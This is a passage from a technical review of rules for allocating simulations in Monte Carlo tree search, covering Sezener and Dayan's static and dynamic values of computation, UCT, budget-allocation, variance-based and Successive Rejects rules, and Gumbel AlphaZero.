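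The 64% has several causes, and the experiment does not separate them. Some of the gain probably comes from allocating time better across the game, whatever rule chooses the simulations. Huang, Coulom and Lin found that time management on the full 19 × 19 board can by itself have a very significant effect on playing strength. Their simplest method, which divides the remaining time by a constant, won 43.2% of its games against the program GNU Go, and more sophisticated methods did better. The first Pachi experiment, with equal average budgets, is better evidence that the root rule itself helps, although the rule did not help at every budget.

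Hay and colleagues tuned the threshold using the results of games against the same opponent, and a different game or program would need its own calibration. The threshold also has no natural meaning. Taken literally, a value of one millionth would make 10,000 simulations worth only one percentage point of winning probability. But the bounds can be many times too high, so the threshold mainly corrects for their looseness.

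The choice of opponent also limits how far the results generalize. The strongest Go programs did not rely on UCT alone, so choosing simulations better at the root may help them less than it helped the plain UCT engine.

### Reused simulations

The value rule assumes that a simulation is useful only for the current move. This assumption fails in Pachi, which keeps the part of the tree below the moves actually played. A simulation of the favourite may therefore save work at the next move even if it doesn't help with the current choice. UCT runs most of its simulations on the favourite, which is wasteful for the current move but builds up the part of the tree that Pachi is likely to reuse.

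Hay and colleagues checked this by turning off reuse for both players, and the value rule won even more often. They admit this comparison is somewhat unfair to Pachi, which normally benefits from reuse. Their stopping rule with saved simulations partly addresses the problem. Its threshold accounts for the value of later computation, but the rule still does not consider which simulations will be useful again. A complete treatment would also include in each simulation's value how much it improves future moves, which they left as an open problem.

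### The deeper nodes

All of these planners still use UCT below the root. Hay and colleagues say they had no better proposal for the deeper nodes, and Tolpin and Shimony regard UCB1 there as far from optimal. A good rule would treat good and bad results differently depending on which root move they fall under. Discovering that a position is even better than expected might change the choice of move if the position is below a rival, but not if it is below the current favourite. UCB1 uses only the averages and counts at the node itself, so it behaves the same way in both cases.

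One way round the problem is to learn a rule for the whole tree. Hay's later doctoral thesis at Berkeley, *Principles of Metalevel Control*, defined a family of rules that choose the next computation based on the state of the entire search tree, including UCT and the rule used in the Go program AlphaGo. Hay started from UCT and improved the rule by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour by trial and error to increase its reward. In the board game Hex, the learned rules beat UCT when the number of computations was small.

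## Static and dynamic values below the root

The value rule for the root treats each first action as a single option with a fixed but unknown value. But in a tree, the planner chooses again after its first action, so that action's value depends on how much the planner will know by then. Sezener and Dayan illustrate this with two rooms, one containing two boxes and the other five. Each box holds an unknown sum of money drawn from the same distribution. A player picks a room and then takes the contents of one box in it.

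Suppose each sum is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the player must choose a box without looking inside any, each room is worth 1/2 on average. If the player can look inside every box after entering, the two-box room is worth 2/3 and the five-box room 5/6, because the highest of $n$ such sums averages $n/(n+1)$. If the player can look inside only some of the boxes, each room's value falls between its values in these two cases.

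| Boxes the player can look into after entering | Two-box room | Five-box room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Two | 0.667 | 0.708 |
| Three | 0.667 | 0.766 |
| All | 0.667 | 0.833 |

With one look, the rooms are still equal, because the player either keeps the revealed sum or takes an unseen box worth 1/2 on average. The five-box room is better only if the player gets at least two looks.

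### Two ways to value an action

Sezener and Dayan define one value for each end of this range. They cut the tree off after $n$ further steps and treat each action at that depth as a leaf with an uncertain value $Q_0(s,a)$. The planner can refine its beliefs about these values by simulation.

The static value of an action assumes that the planner will learn nothing more before acting down the tree. At a leaf it is the posterior mean, $Q^{\mathrm{stat}}_0(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Q_0(s,a)]$. Above the leaves it follows the Bellman equation:

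$$Q^{\mathrm{stat}}_n(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{\mathrm{stat}}_{n-1}(s',a')\right]$$

The dynamic value assumes that the planner will know every leaf value exactly when it makes its later choices. It uses the same recursion on the uncertain values themselves and takes the average only at the end:

$$U_n(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} U_{n-1}(s',a')\right], \qquad Q^{\mathrm{dyn}}_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[U_n(s,a)]$$

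with $U_0 = Q_0$. The static value is a maximum of expectations and the dynamic value is an expectation of a maximum. For the five-box room they are 0.5 and 0.833.

In the master's thesis *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Sezener (2018) calls the difference between static and dynamic values "optionality" and compares it to a flexible flight ticket. A traveller pays more for the right to change the date because the weather forecast may change. Similarly, an action that leaves several uncertain options open is worth more to a planner that will learn about them before choosing.

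The static and dynamic values bound an action's value to a planner that runs any fixed set of $k$ further computations before acting.

1. Each new result moves the leaf means up or down, and their average movement is zero. The highest of several fluctuating means rises on average, so the expected static value after the computations is at least the static value now.
2. After the computations, the static value is still at most the dynamic value, because perfect knowledge of the leaves cannot make later choices worse on average. The dynamic value after the computations equals the dynamic value now on average, because both are averages of the same unknown quantity $U_n$.

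The table of looks shows both bounds, with each extra look raising the room's value but never above the dynamic value.

### The value of a look before choosing

Suppose the player can also look into one box before choosing a room. Sezener and Dayan define the value of a computation as before, as the expected rise in the highest action value, but with either static or dynamic values in place of the posterior means. They define Bayesian simple regret in the tree in a similar way:

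$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U_n(s,a)\right] - \max_a Q_n(s,a)$$

where $Q_n$ is either the static or the dynamic value and $s$ is the root. The first term is what the planner would expect if it learned every leaf value before its first action. For the seven boxes it is 7/8, or 0.875.

| Quantity | With static values | With dynamic values |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the two-box room | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Value of the five-box room | 0.500 | 0.833 |
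| Bayesian simple regret | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Value of a look into the two-box room | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| Value of a look into the five-box room | 0.125 | 0 |

With static values, looking into one box is worth the same in either room, because the player can take that box if it holds more than 1/2. With dynamic values, a look is worth something only if it could change which room the player enters first. Looking into a box in the five-box room is therefore worth nothing. Even if the box is empty, the other four make the room worth 0.8, so the player would enter it anyway and could look then. Looking into a box in the two-box room is worth a little, because finding more than about 0.816 would make that room the better one.

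Each measure is right only under its own assumption. The next table gives the player's average winnings after looking once and then choosing a room. In the static row, the player looks into the two-box room and breaks ties in favour of the five-box room.

| How the player chooses | No looks after entering | Every box open after entering |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the five-box room without looking | 0.500 | 0.833 |
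| One look, static values | 0.625 | 0.813 |
| One look, dynamic values | 0.575 | 0.848 |

If every box will be open later, the player with static values does worse than one who never looked. After seeing a sum of 0.6, that player chooses the two-box room over five boxes that would probably hold something better. If there are no later looks, the player with dynamic values ignores a sum of 0.6 and takes a blind box instead.

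The cancellation that links value and regret without a tree also applies here, so running the computation with the highest static value gives the largest expected one-step fall in static regret. The same holds for dynamic values and dynamic regret. In the example, one look lowers static regret from 0.375 to 0.25 on average.

### Comparing with the old best action

The second form of the definition subtracts the old favourite's new value instead of its old one. The two forms can differ in a tree with static values, because the planner expects computation to raise the favourite's static value by improving the choice among the leaves below. The second form subtracts this rise, so it ignores any improvement in later choices and is never larger than the first.

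Sezener gives an example in which it is zero. The left action leads to a choice between two leaves, each with a mean of 0. The right action is worth −1, which the planner can treat as known. The planner's belief about each left leaf has a standard deviation of 1, as does the noise in one simulation.

| Value of simulating one left leaf once | Result |
|---|---|
| Static values, new best minus old best's old value | 0.28 |
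| Static values, new best minus old best's new value | 0 |
| Dynamic values, either form | 0 |

No single result can make the planner go right, because the leaf it did not simulate still has a mean of 0. The second form is therefore zero for both leaves, and the planner stops at once, even though there is a probability of about 2.5% that both left leaves are worth less than −1. The first form keeps it going, because a good result for one leaf would improve the planner's second choice.

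In Othello, the comparison with the favourite's old score failed. When the planner makes every choice itself, static values can only rise on average, so this comparison never produces a negative value.

With dynamic values the two forms are always equal, because the favourite's dynamic value stays constant on average. Sezener and Dayan conclude that dynamic values avoid the early stopping problem. They also state that, with unlimited computation, the static and dynamic rules both find the best action at the root. They argue that both rules simulate every leaf infinitely often, as the knowledge-gradient procedure does when there is no tree.

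That argument works for static values. When beliefs are normally distributed, simulating an uncertain leaf always has positive value, so the planner never permanently abandons a leaf, and all its estimates converge to the true values.

The argument fails for dynamic values, as the last row of the table shows. Whatever one simulation reveals about a left leaf, the other left leaf keeps a mean of 0, so the left action's dynamic value cannot fall below 0. The planner would go left after any single result, and its estimate for going left stays the same on average, so the simulation has a value of zero. The dynamic rule then stops too, even though going right may be better. This is unavoidable because the two forms are equal, and the second is zero whenever no single result can change the preferred action.

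Stopping here loses little if the planner can examine the leaves after moving left, because the dynamic regret is only 0.007. The static regret is 0.571, almost all of it from the second choice. That figure applies if the planner must commit to both moves when it stops, and in that case the planner should keep computing.

### The algorithm

Sezener and Dayan turn these definitions into a form of Monte Carlo tree search.

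1. Expand the tree fully to a fixed depth below the root and give its leaves a joint normal prior.
2. Calculate the value of simulating each leaf once, with static or dynamic values, and pick the leaf with the highest.
3. Draw the next state from that leaf. If the search has not been there before, start a new UCT tree at that state. Run one UCT simulation in the tree and treat its return as the leaf's true value plus normal noise.
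4. Update the beliefs about the leaves and return to step 2. Stop when the budget runs out or no simulation has a positive value.
5. Take the root action with the highest static or dynamic value.

The value calculation replaces UCT for several levels at the top of the tree, not just for the first move. UCT chooses the moves below that fixed depth, where values affect the root less and a rule that needs little computation is enough.

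### Calculating static values

If every action is deterministic, the planner can reach any leaf. An action's static value is then the highest mean among the leaves below it, with rewards along the path included. The highest static value at the root is the highest such mean among all the leaves, and the static rule is the knowledge-gradient procedure with leaves as its options. If the planner's beliefs about the leaves are independent, the closed formula for one normal simulation gives the exact value of simulating each leaf, using the gap between that leaf's mean and the highest mean among the others.

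A leaf's rival may lie below the same root action. Suppose the left action has leaves with means of 0.60 and 0.58, and the right action's best leaf has a mean of 0.40. With a belief standard deviation of 0.1 and noise of 0.3, simulating the 0.58 leaf has a value of 0.005, and simulating the 0.40 leaf has a value of practically zero. The static rule therefore uses its simulations to choose between the two left leaves, although the first move is hardly in doubt. A planner that will search again after moving could make that choice later.

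If the leaf values are correlated, one result shifts all of the means. The shifts all depend on a single random number $Z$, so leaf $i$ has a new mean of $m_i + s_i Z$. The maximum of these straight lines is made of straight segments, and the planner can integrate it one segment at a time. *Useful Bounds on the Expected Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (Ross, 2003) uses the same method for perfectly dependent variables. Suppose one simulation typically shifts leaf A's mean by 0.7 and leaf B's by 0.35 in the same direction. If the two means start equal, the simulation separates them by only 0.35, so it is worth 0.14 instead of the 0.28 it would be worth if B's mean did not change.

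If actions have uncertain outcomes, the planner has to average over them at each level, which takes more computation but still gives an exact answer.

### Bounding dynamic values

Dynamic values are much harder, because the expected maximum of several normal variables has no simple formula in general. The planner could estimate it by drawing many random sets of leaf values, but Sezener and Dayan use a bound that T. L. Lai and Herbert Robbins published in 1976. For any number $c$,

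$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i X_i\right] \le c + \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\max(X_i - c,\, 0)\right]$$

The highest variable can exceed $c$ by no more than the sum of all the excesses over $c$, so the inequality holds regardless of how the variables are correlated. According to Ross, $c$ is best chosen so that each variable's probability of exceeding it, summed over all the variables, equals one.

For two boxes with sums spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best $c$ is 0.5 and the bound is 0.75, compared with a true value of 0.667 if the boxes are independent. For five such boxes, the best $c$ is 0.8 and the bound is 0.9, compared with a true value of 0.833. The bound is exact for the least favourable correlation between the boxes. For example, if the second of two boxes always held one minus the sum in the first, the higher sum would average 0.75.

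For a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each term of the sum is

$$\sigma^2 f(c) + (\mu - c)\,(1 - F(c))$$

where $f$ is the variable's density and $F$ its cumulative distribution. Sezener and Dayan's paper prints $F(c)$ in place of $f(c)$ in the first part, and so does the thesis. This is a misprint, and a simple case shows that the printed formula is not an upper bound. Take two independent normal variables with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The true expected maximum is 0.056. The correct formula gives 0.080 and the printed one gives 0.010. The derivative that the paper uses in its algorithm is correct, since differentiating the corrected formula with respect to $\sigma$ gives exactly that expression.

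The algorithm needs to know how much one more simulation would change the bound, which the paper calls $\lambda$. To avoid averaging over every possible result, Sezener and Dayan treat the number of simulations $n$ of a leaf as continuous and differentiate, holding $c$ fixed:

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial n} = \phi(z)\,\frac{d\sigma}{dn} + (1 - F(c))\,\frac{d\mu}{dn}, \qquad z = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

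The first part comes from the shrinking uncertainty about the leaf and is always negative. The second comes from the leaf's mean moving from the prior towards the average of its results, and is also negative if the prior mean is higher than that average. With a sufficiently optimistic prior, each simulation should therefore lower the bound.

Sezener calls the resulting procedure the Upper Expectation Bound algorithm. It finds the root action with the highest bound, then simulates the leaf below it whose next simulation would lower that bound fastest. Suppose the action has two leaves, the prior mean is 1, the prior and noise standard deviations are both 1, and the simulations of each leaf have averaged 0.6. If one leaf has been simulated once and the other four times, simulating the first again lowers the bound about five times as fast as simulating the second.

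Unlike the definition, this procedure does not check whether a result could change the choice of root action, and it always simulates below the action that looks best by an optimistic measure. Both differences make it closer to UCT than to the value of computation. It also avoids the zero values that make the exact dynamic rule stop, because the sensitivity of an uncertain leaf is rarely zero.

The bound reduces each root action to a single maximum over leaves, which is possible only if the planner can choose which leaf it reaches. When outcomes are uncertain, a planner could draw the outcome of every action in advance, calculate the bound for that fixed version of the tree, and average over many draws. Sezener notes that this average is also an upper bound. It overestimates because the planner chooses its actions in each fixed version knowing the random outcomes further down the tree.

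### Tests against other rules

Sezener and Dayan compared the algorithm with UCT, the root-only value rule of Hay and colleagues, and two Bayesian methods, giving each the same number of simulations. Bayes-UCT, by Gerald Tesauro and colleagues, estimates a normal distribution for the value of each node and adds an exploration bonus based on its spread. At each node, Thompson sampling draws a random value for each action from the planner's beliefs and follows the action with the highest draw. Sezener and Dayan tuned the settings of every method by grid search.

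One set of tests used a binary tree with seven levels of left-or-right choices and 128 noisy slot machines, or arms, at the bottom. Each choice took the planner to the chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise to the other side. The planner could run up to 128 simulations. The algorithm calculated values for the top four levels, which have 16 leaves. The other test was peg solitaire, in which a peg removes its neighbour by jumping over it. The board was 4 × 4 with nine randomly placed pegs, and the aim was to leave as few pegs as possible.

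| Test | Random problems | Methods of Sezener and Dayan tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with correlated rewards | 10,000 | Static | Static rule had the lowest regret |
| Tree with uncorrelated rewards | 5,000 | Static | Static rule and Bayes-UCT tied for the lowest regret |
| Peg solitaire | 200 | Static and dynamic | Static rule best at small budgets; dynamic rule and Thompson sampling tied for best at large ones |

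Peg solitaire shows the same pattern as the boxes. With a small budget, the planner learns little more before it acts, so static values are closer to the truth. With a large budget, uncertain options are worth more because the planner can resolve the uncertainty. Peg solitaire is the only test of dynamic values, which took too much computation to calculate in the trees because their transitions are random.

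The static rule won most clearly on the correlated trees, but it was the only rule whose prior included the correlations. Sezener and Dayan ran the uncorrelated test to check whether this fully explained the win, and concluded that it did not. The correlations may have helped less than they seem to. The arms lie on a line, and under the usual form of the formula that generated their rewards, the rewards of neighbouring arms have a correlation of 0.61, but those of arms three places apart have a correlation of only 0.01. Each of the 16 leaves covers eight adjacent arms, so most of the correlation is within a leaf, and the average rewards of two adjacent leaves have a correlation of only about 0.05.

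In the uncorrelated test, the choice of root action mattered very little. According to the paper's appendix, each arm's average reward was between 0.45 and 0.55. Averaging over so many arms, with each action leading to the wrong side a quarter of the time, leaves the two root actions only about 0.003 apart on average. A planner that picked one at random would have an expected regret of about 0.0013. The noise in a single simulation had a standard deviation of 0.1, so no method could learn much about such small differences from 128 simulations. The test used 5,000 trees, so the tie with Bayes-UCT is real, but it is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on decisions that matter more.

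The two accounts of the peg solitaire test also differ on whether leaf values are correlated. Sezener's thesis describes a program that treats them as independent, and offers this as a reason for the weaker results on this test, while the 2020 paper describes a prior with correlations. In both versions, neither the static nor the dynamic rule is ahead at every budget, so a user would need to know roughly how much computation is available before choosing one.

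### Costs and assumptions

All of these comparisons count simulations rather than time, and the value calculations take a lot of computation. With independent beliefs and certain outcomes, the static rule needs about as much computation as Bayes-UCT or Thompson sampling. With correlated beliefs about $m$ leaves, the work for each candidate simulation grows as $m^2 \log m$. Sezener gives the example of a game with 20 moves per position, in which a tree two moves deep has 400 leaves. Valuing all 400 exactly would take roughly half a billion steps for every simulation run. Sezener and Dayan accept that the method may be worthwhile only when the simulations themselves take a lot of computation.

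Dropping the correlations makes the calculation quick but requires more simulations. To estimate 400 independent values, the planner has to simulate every leaf several times, for a few thousand simulations in total. If a result for one leaf also updated the estimates for similar leaves, the planner could need far fewer simulations. But someone has to supply the pattern of correlations, which Sezener regards as a practical weakness because finding a good pattern may take careful work for each new problem.

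The fixed depth adds to the difficulty because this algorithm expands every line equally to the chosen depth, whereas ordinary tree search deepens promising lines and leaves the others shallow. Sezener gives two reasons why growing the tree selectively is hard. When the planner expands a leaf, it cannot tell which of the new leaves its past simulations of that leaf should count towards. The planner would also need a value for the expansion itself, which is much harder to calculate than the value of one more simulation.

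The method also treats the drifting UCT returns from each leaf as draws from a fixed distribution. Early returns are low, so a planner that doesn't correct for them becomes confident in an underestimate. Sezener points out that static values can still serve as lower bounds on the true values, but dynamic values are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds. The planner could give old results less weight or use only the most recent ones, but Sezener notes that combining this with Bayesian updating requires care.

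A planner that knows how many computations it will run should ideally use a value between the static and dynamic ones, as in the middle rows of the table of looks. To calculate that value, the planner would have to know how it will divide those computations among the leaves, and Sezener does not solve this problem.

### Later work

Later researchers have used the distinction between the two values more than the algorithm. Tuisov uses the distinction to explain why expanding a node can be worthwhile even when no immediate result could change the choice at the root, because the expansion makes useful computations possible further down the tree. But Tuisov's "dynamic value of computation" means the value of a computation if the planner allocates all its remaining computation optimally. For a player with two looks left, this would use the 0.708 in the first table rather than the 0.833. Tuisov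 does not test either measure in a search program.

The planner in *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024) also keeps probability distributions over the values in its tree, but it applies Thompson sampling to whole branches instead of calculating the value of a simulation. This choice made it possible to prove the first regret guarantees for Thompson sampling in tree search that hold after a finite number of simulations. Sezener and Dayan's static and dynamic rules have no such guarantee for budgets between one simulation and infinitely many.

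## Other rules for allocating search, compared with the value of computation

Calculating the value of a simulation itself takes computation, so most planners use a quick score or a fixed schedule instead. Some of these rules approximate the value of computation, while others are designed for a different goal, such as a high probability of picking the best action.

### How UCT follows from the value of a simulation

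Tuisov's derivation of UCT, outlined in the section on choosing simulations at the root, starts from the full value of a simulation, which assumes that the planner uses all its later computation optimally. The derivation then makes three approximations. It replaces the full value with the myopic value, considers only the choice within each node on the way down, and uses an optimistic estimate of each branch's value.

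The last approximation produces the formula. For a branch with $m$ independent returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most $\delta$ that the true value exceeds the average by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. If the node has had $M$ simulations and the planner sets $\delta = M^{-k}$, the optimistic estimate is

$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{k\ln M}{2m_a}}$$

This is the UCT score with $k = 4c^2$, so the exploration constant $c$ sets how cautious the planner is. The chance that a branch is better than its score is at most $1/M^4$ with $c = 1$, and at most $1/M$ with $c = 0.5$. The derivation does not favour either value.

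A rule loses the most by considering only the choice within each node. Suppose the planner has simulated the bridge ten times with five successes and the ford ten times with four. UCT with $c = 1$ scores them 1.27 and 1.17, regardless of the motorway's value. If the planner knows that the motorway's value is 0.52, one more success on the bridge would raise the bridge's posterior mean from 0.50 to 0.54 and change the choice of road, so the value of simulating the bridge once more is 0.009. If the motorway's value is 0.80, one more simulation cannot change the choice, so its value is zero.

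Tuisov lists two other losses. UCT ignores correlations between the values that pass up the tree, and it gives a simulation no credit for the further simulations it makes possible. UCT's exploration bonus uses visit counts to measure uncertainty about a branch, but it doesn't estimate how resolving that uncertainty would affect the root decision.

### Maximising the chance of a correct choice

Li, Fu and Xu (2020), in *An Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Tree Policy for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, applied a method from ranking and selection at every node of a search tree. The planner's belief about each action is normal, centred on the average return, with variance $\sigma_a^2/m_a$, where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of a single return. With $\alpha$ as the current favourite, the probability that it is truly the best is at least

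$$1 - \sum_{a \ne \alpha} P(\theta_a \ge \theta_\alpha)$$

For large budgets, the division of simulations that maximises this bound satisfies

$$\frac{m_a}{m_b} = \left(\frac{\sigma_a/\Delta_a}{\sigma_b/\Delta_b}\right)^2, \qquad m_\alpha = \sigma_\alpha\sqrt{\sum_{a\ne\alpha} \frac{m_a^2}{\sigma_a^2}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are any two actions other than the favourite and $\Delta$ is an action's gap from it. Noisy actions and close rivals therefore get more simulations. Before each simulation, the planner works out the ideal division of one more simulation than it has run so far, then simulates the action that is furthest below its target.

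Li, Fu and Xu prove that the probability of a correct choice tends to 1 as the search budget grows, but they don't show how quickly. They compared their rule with UCT on a stock-ordering problem and on noughts and crosses, measuring how often each planner found the best first action.

| Problem | Simulations | Lead over UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering, two nearly equal orders | 10,000–20,000 | about 10 points |
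| Stock ordering, easier version | 50–170 | about 20 points below 100 simulations, then shrinking |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 300–700 | about 10 points, shrinking at larger budgets |
| Noughts and crosses, opponent plays UCT | 300–700 | about 5 points below 500, then little |

In the hardest case, the best order was four units and the next best was three. The planner ran an average of 8,468 of its 20,000 simulations on the best order and 8,486 on the next best. This is sensible for telling the two apart, but the criterion treats choosing a slightly worse order as just as bad as choosing a much worse one. The rule accounts for the gaps and the noise that determine the value of a simulation but ignores the size of the loss, so it has no natural stopping point.

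### Influence times variance

Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Driven Exploration*, start from the planner's estimate of the best value at a node. They replace the maximum of the averages with a smooth version,

$$Y = \tau \ln \sum_a e^{\bar{x}_a/\tau}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls the smoothing. The influence of action $a$ is the rate at which $Y$ changes with its average, $w_a = e^{\bar{x}_a/\tau}/\sum_b e^{\bar{x}_b/\tau}$. To a first approximation, one more simulation of $a$ lowers the variance of $Y$ by

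$$w_a^2\,\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m_a(m_a+1)}$$

and the planner simulates the action for which this is largest.

In the motivating example, one action returns 2 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its true value is 0.60. Two steadier actions are worth 0.59 and 0.56. After 40 simulations of each action, the noisy one happens to average 0.42. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{m}$ raises this only to 0.58, so an optimistic rule with that bonus neglects the best action. The variance rule with $\tau = 0.1$ scores it more than 200 times as high as either of the others.

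The next table applies four rules to the example from the root-selection section, with averages of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30 after 100, 50 and 20 simulations. The last column shows how each rule would divide a very long search if the averages stayed the same.

| Rule | Simulates next | Long-run shares |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | third action | 99%, 0.9%, 0.03% |
| Value rule of Tolpin and Shimony | second action | 49%, 49%, 1.4% |
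| Budget allocation | second action | 49%, 50%, 1.2% |
| Variance rule, $\tau = 0.1$ | second action | 60%, 37%, 3% |

The budget-allocation rule almost reproduces the value rule, although it has a different objective. The variance rule favours the action with the highest average because it is designed to estimate the best value accurately. If one action averages 0.9 and a rival is certainly worth 0.1, the rule keeps simulating the first, although the choice is settled. It measures uncertainty about the best action's value, which matters for passing values up a tree, but does not account for whether that uncertainty could change the choice.

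Luong and colleagues compared the error rates of many rules on four problems without a tree, with 20,000 runs on each. Sequential Halving, one of the rules in the table below, divides its budget equally among rounds and drops the worse half of the actions after each round.

| Rule | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 33.2% | 38.7% | 28.5% | 33.0% |
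| Sequential Halving | 29.1% | 29.1% | 15.8% | 19.6% |
| Successive Rejects (drops one action at a time) | 16.1% | 20.7% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Best rival rule | 15.6% | 20.7% | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| Variance rule, $\tau = 0.05$ | 12.9% | 17.3% | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Variance rule, $\tau = 0.1$ | 14.0% | 19.3% | 7.3% | 13.8% |

The variance rule has the lowest error on every problem only if the user picks the right temperature for each. On the fourth problem its lead is too small to distinguish from chance.

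In trees, it recommended better actions than UCT and five other planners on most of the grid worlds tested, especially where outcomes were very random. It also estimated the root's value most accurately in synthetic trees. Luong and colleagues prove that its probability of choosing a wrong root action falls exponentially with the number of simulations, but the constants in the exponent depend on the problem.

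### Successive Rejects in a game tree

*ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Li, Nguyen and Jun, 2026) gives a guarantee with explicit constants for a small kind of game tree. The program has $K$ moves, and the opponent has $L$ replies to each. Simulating a reply gives a noisy score, and a move is worth as much as its lowest-scoring reply. After $n$ simulations, the program should choose a move whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best move's, and it does not need to know $\varepsilon$.

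The program works in phases. In each phase it does the following.

1. It simulates every remaining reply until each has had $(n-KL)/(\ell R)$ simulations in total, rounded up. Here $R$ is the number of replies still in play and $\ell = \tfrac12 + \sum_{r=2}^{KL} \tfrac1r$.
2. It finds each move's lowest average and takes the move with the highest of these as its favourite.
3. It gives every reply a gap. For a reply to the favourite, this is the reply's average minus the lowest average of the strongest rival move. For a reply to any other move, it is the larger of two numbers: how far that move's lowest average is below the favourite's, and how far the reply's own average is above its move's lowest.
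4. It finds the largest gap. If all the remaining replies to some rival move have this gap, it removes the whole move. Otherwise it removes one reply with the largest gap.

The rule stops when one move is left. When the gap for a reply is large, the program has already settled that reply's place, so later simulations go to the hard comparisons.

In the Othello example from the game-tree section, move A has replies scoring 0.60 and 0.65, move B has 0.50 and 0.70, and move C has 0.30 and 0.55. Suppose these scores are success rates, $n = 1{,}000$, and, for simplicity, the averages are always exact.

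| Phase | Simulations per remaining reply | Gaps | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | A1 0.10, A2 0.15, B1 0.10, B2 0.20, C1 0.30, C2 0.30 | all of C |
| 2 | 128 | A1 0.10, A2 0.15, B1 0.10, B2 0.20 | B2 |
| 3 | 170 | A1 0.10, A2 0.15, B1 0.10 | A2 |
| 4 | 255 | A1 0.10, B1 0.10 | B |

The program plays A after 978 simulations. The first three replies it drops are the ones whose expansion had no value in Russell and Wefald's program. It must remove all of C at once, because if it dropped only C1, the lowest remaining reply would score 0.55 and C would look better than B.

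The guarantee is

$$P(\text{chosen move is more than } \varepsilon \text{ below the best}) \le 2K^2L^2\exp\left(-\frac{n-KL}{128\,\ell\,H(\varepsilon)}\right)$$

The difficulty $H(\varepsilon)$ is the largest value of $r/\Delta_{(r)}^2$, where $\Delta_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th smallest true gap and $r$ starts at the rank of the best unacceptable move's gap. In the example, $H(0) = 200$. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, B is also acceptable, so $H$ falls to 67 and the same bound needs about a third as many simulations.

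The bound is very loose in practice. For $\varepsilon = 0$, it falls below 1 only after about 213,000 simulations, or 53,000 after adjusting for success-or-failure results, which are less noisy than the theorem allows. Yet with 255 simulations each, the final comparison between A1 and B1 is wrong only about 1% of the time.

Li, Nguyen and Jun tested the method on trees with ten moves and ten replies to each, with budgets from 2,000 to 10,000 and 1,000 runs per setting. It made fewer errors than uniform sampling at every budget. It also beat two methods that waste simulations on clearly bad moves because they look for each move's weakest reply before comparing the moves. The tests did not include UCT or a value-of-computation rule, and the theorem covers only trees two moves deep.

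Compared with the value of computation, the method keeps the structure of the root decision, including the opponent's choice, but it has no prior and no penalty for running a simulation. It accounts for the size of a mistake only through $\varepsilon$.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

A program can also keep simulating until the statistical evidence for its current answer is strong enough. Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* to decide whether the root's value is at least a given threshold, with an error probability of at most $\delta$. For very small $\delta$, their method needs as few simulations as any method with this error guarantee can.

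To show that it can reach the threshold, the program needs to confirm only one good move, so the ideal division puts all simulations into the move that is easiest to confirm. To confirm that move, it has to show that every reply still leaves the program at or above the threshold, and the replies closest to the threshold need the most simulations. In the Othello example with a threshold of 0.55, the ideal division is 80% to A1, 20% to A2 and none to B or C, and it needs about $245\ln(1/\delta)$ simulations.

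The program doesn't know the true scores, so it follows the ideal division for its current estimates and occasionally samples neglected leaves. At each step, Nameki and colleagues' program simulates the leaf with the highest ratio of ideal share to simulations so far, whereas the usual method compares the two by subtraction. Using the ratio reduced the number of simulations needed several-fold. It also reduced the work per step from linear to logarithmic in the number of leaves if the tree is balanced.

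The stopping rule depends on the probability of error and includes no penalty for time. A program that must reach 99% confidence before stopping will therefore search for a long time when the root value is just above the threshold, even if an error would do almost no harm.

### Sequential Halving in Gumbel AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search improves on the suggestions. Gumbel AlphaZero, which Ivo Danihelka and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses Sequential Halving at the root. It adds Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each move's probability under the network and keeps the moves with the highest totals, which is equivalent to sampling moves from the network's probabilities without replacement.

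With 16 candidate moves and 64 simulations, the program runs four rounds of 16 simulations. It gives each candidate one simulation in the first round, then two to each of the best eight, four to each of the best four and eight to each of the last two. To rank the moves, it adds a scaled search value to each move's noisy total. If the search values are correct, the final choice is on average at least as good as following the network. Danihelka and colleagues reported that the program's improvement over earlier versions was largest when it had few simulations.

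Below the root, the program aims for an improved version of the network's policy. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give the formula:

$$\pi'(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{\beta q(a)}, \qquad \beta = \left(c_{\text{visit}} + \max_b m_b\right) c_{\text{scale}}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $q(a)$ its search value, and the two constants $c$ are settings. If $\beta$ is 10, a move whose value is 0.1 higher gets 2.7 times the weight. As visits accumulate, $\beta$ grows and the search values outweigh the network's suggestion.

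Oren and colleagues describe the visit count as a proxy for how accurate the values are. They also cite a proof by Grill and colleagues that UCT's visits approximately solve the problem of finding a policy that has a high value but stays close to a reference policy. On this reading, UCT improves a policy step by step without considering the value of any particular simulation. Gumbel AlphaZero likewise doesn't estimate whether a result would change the root decision. The network's suggestions act as a prior by ruling out most moves before the search starts.

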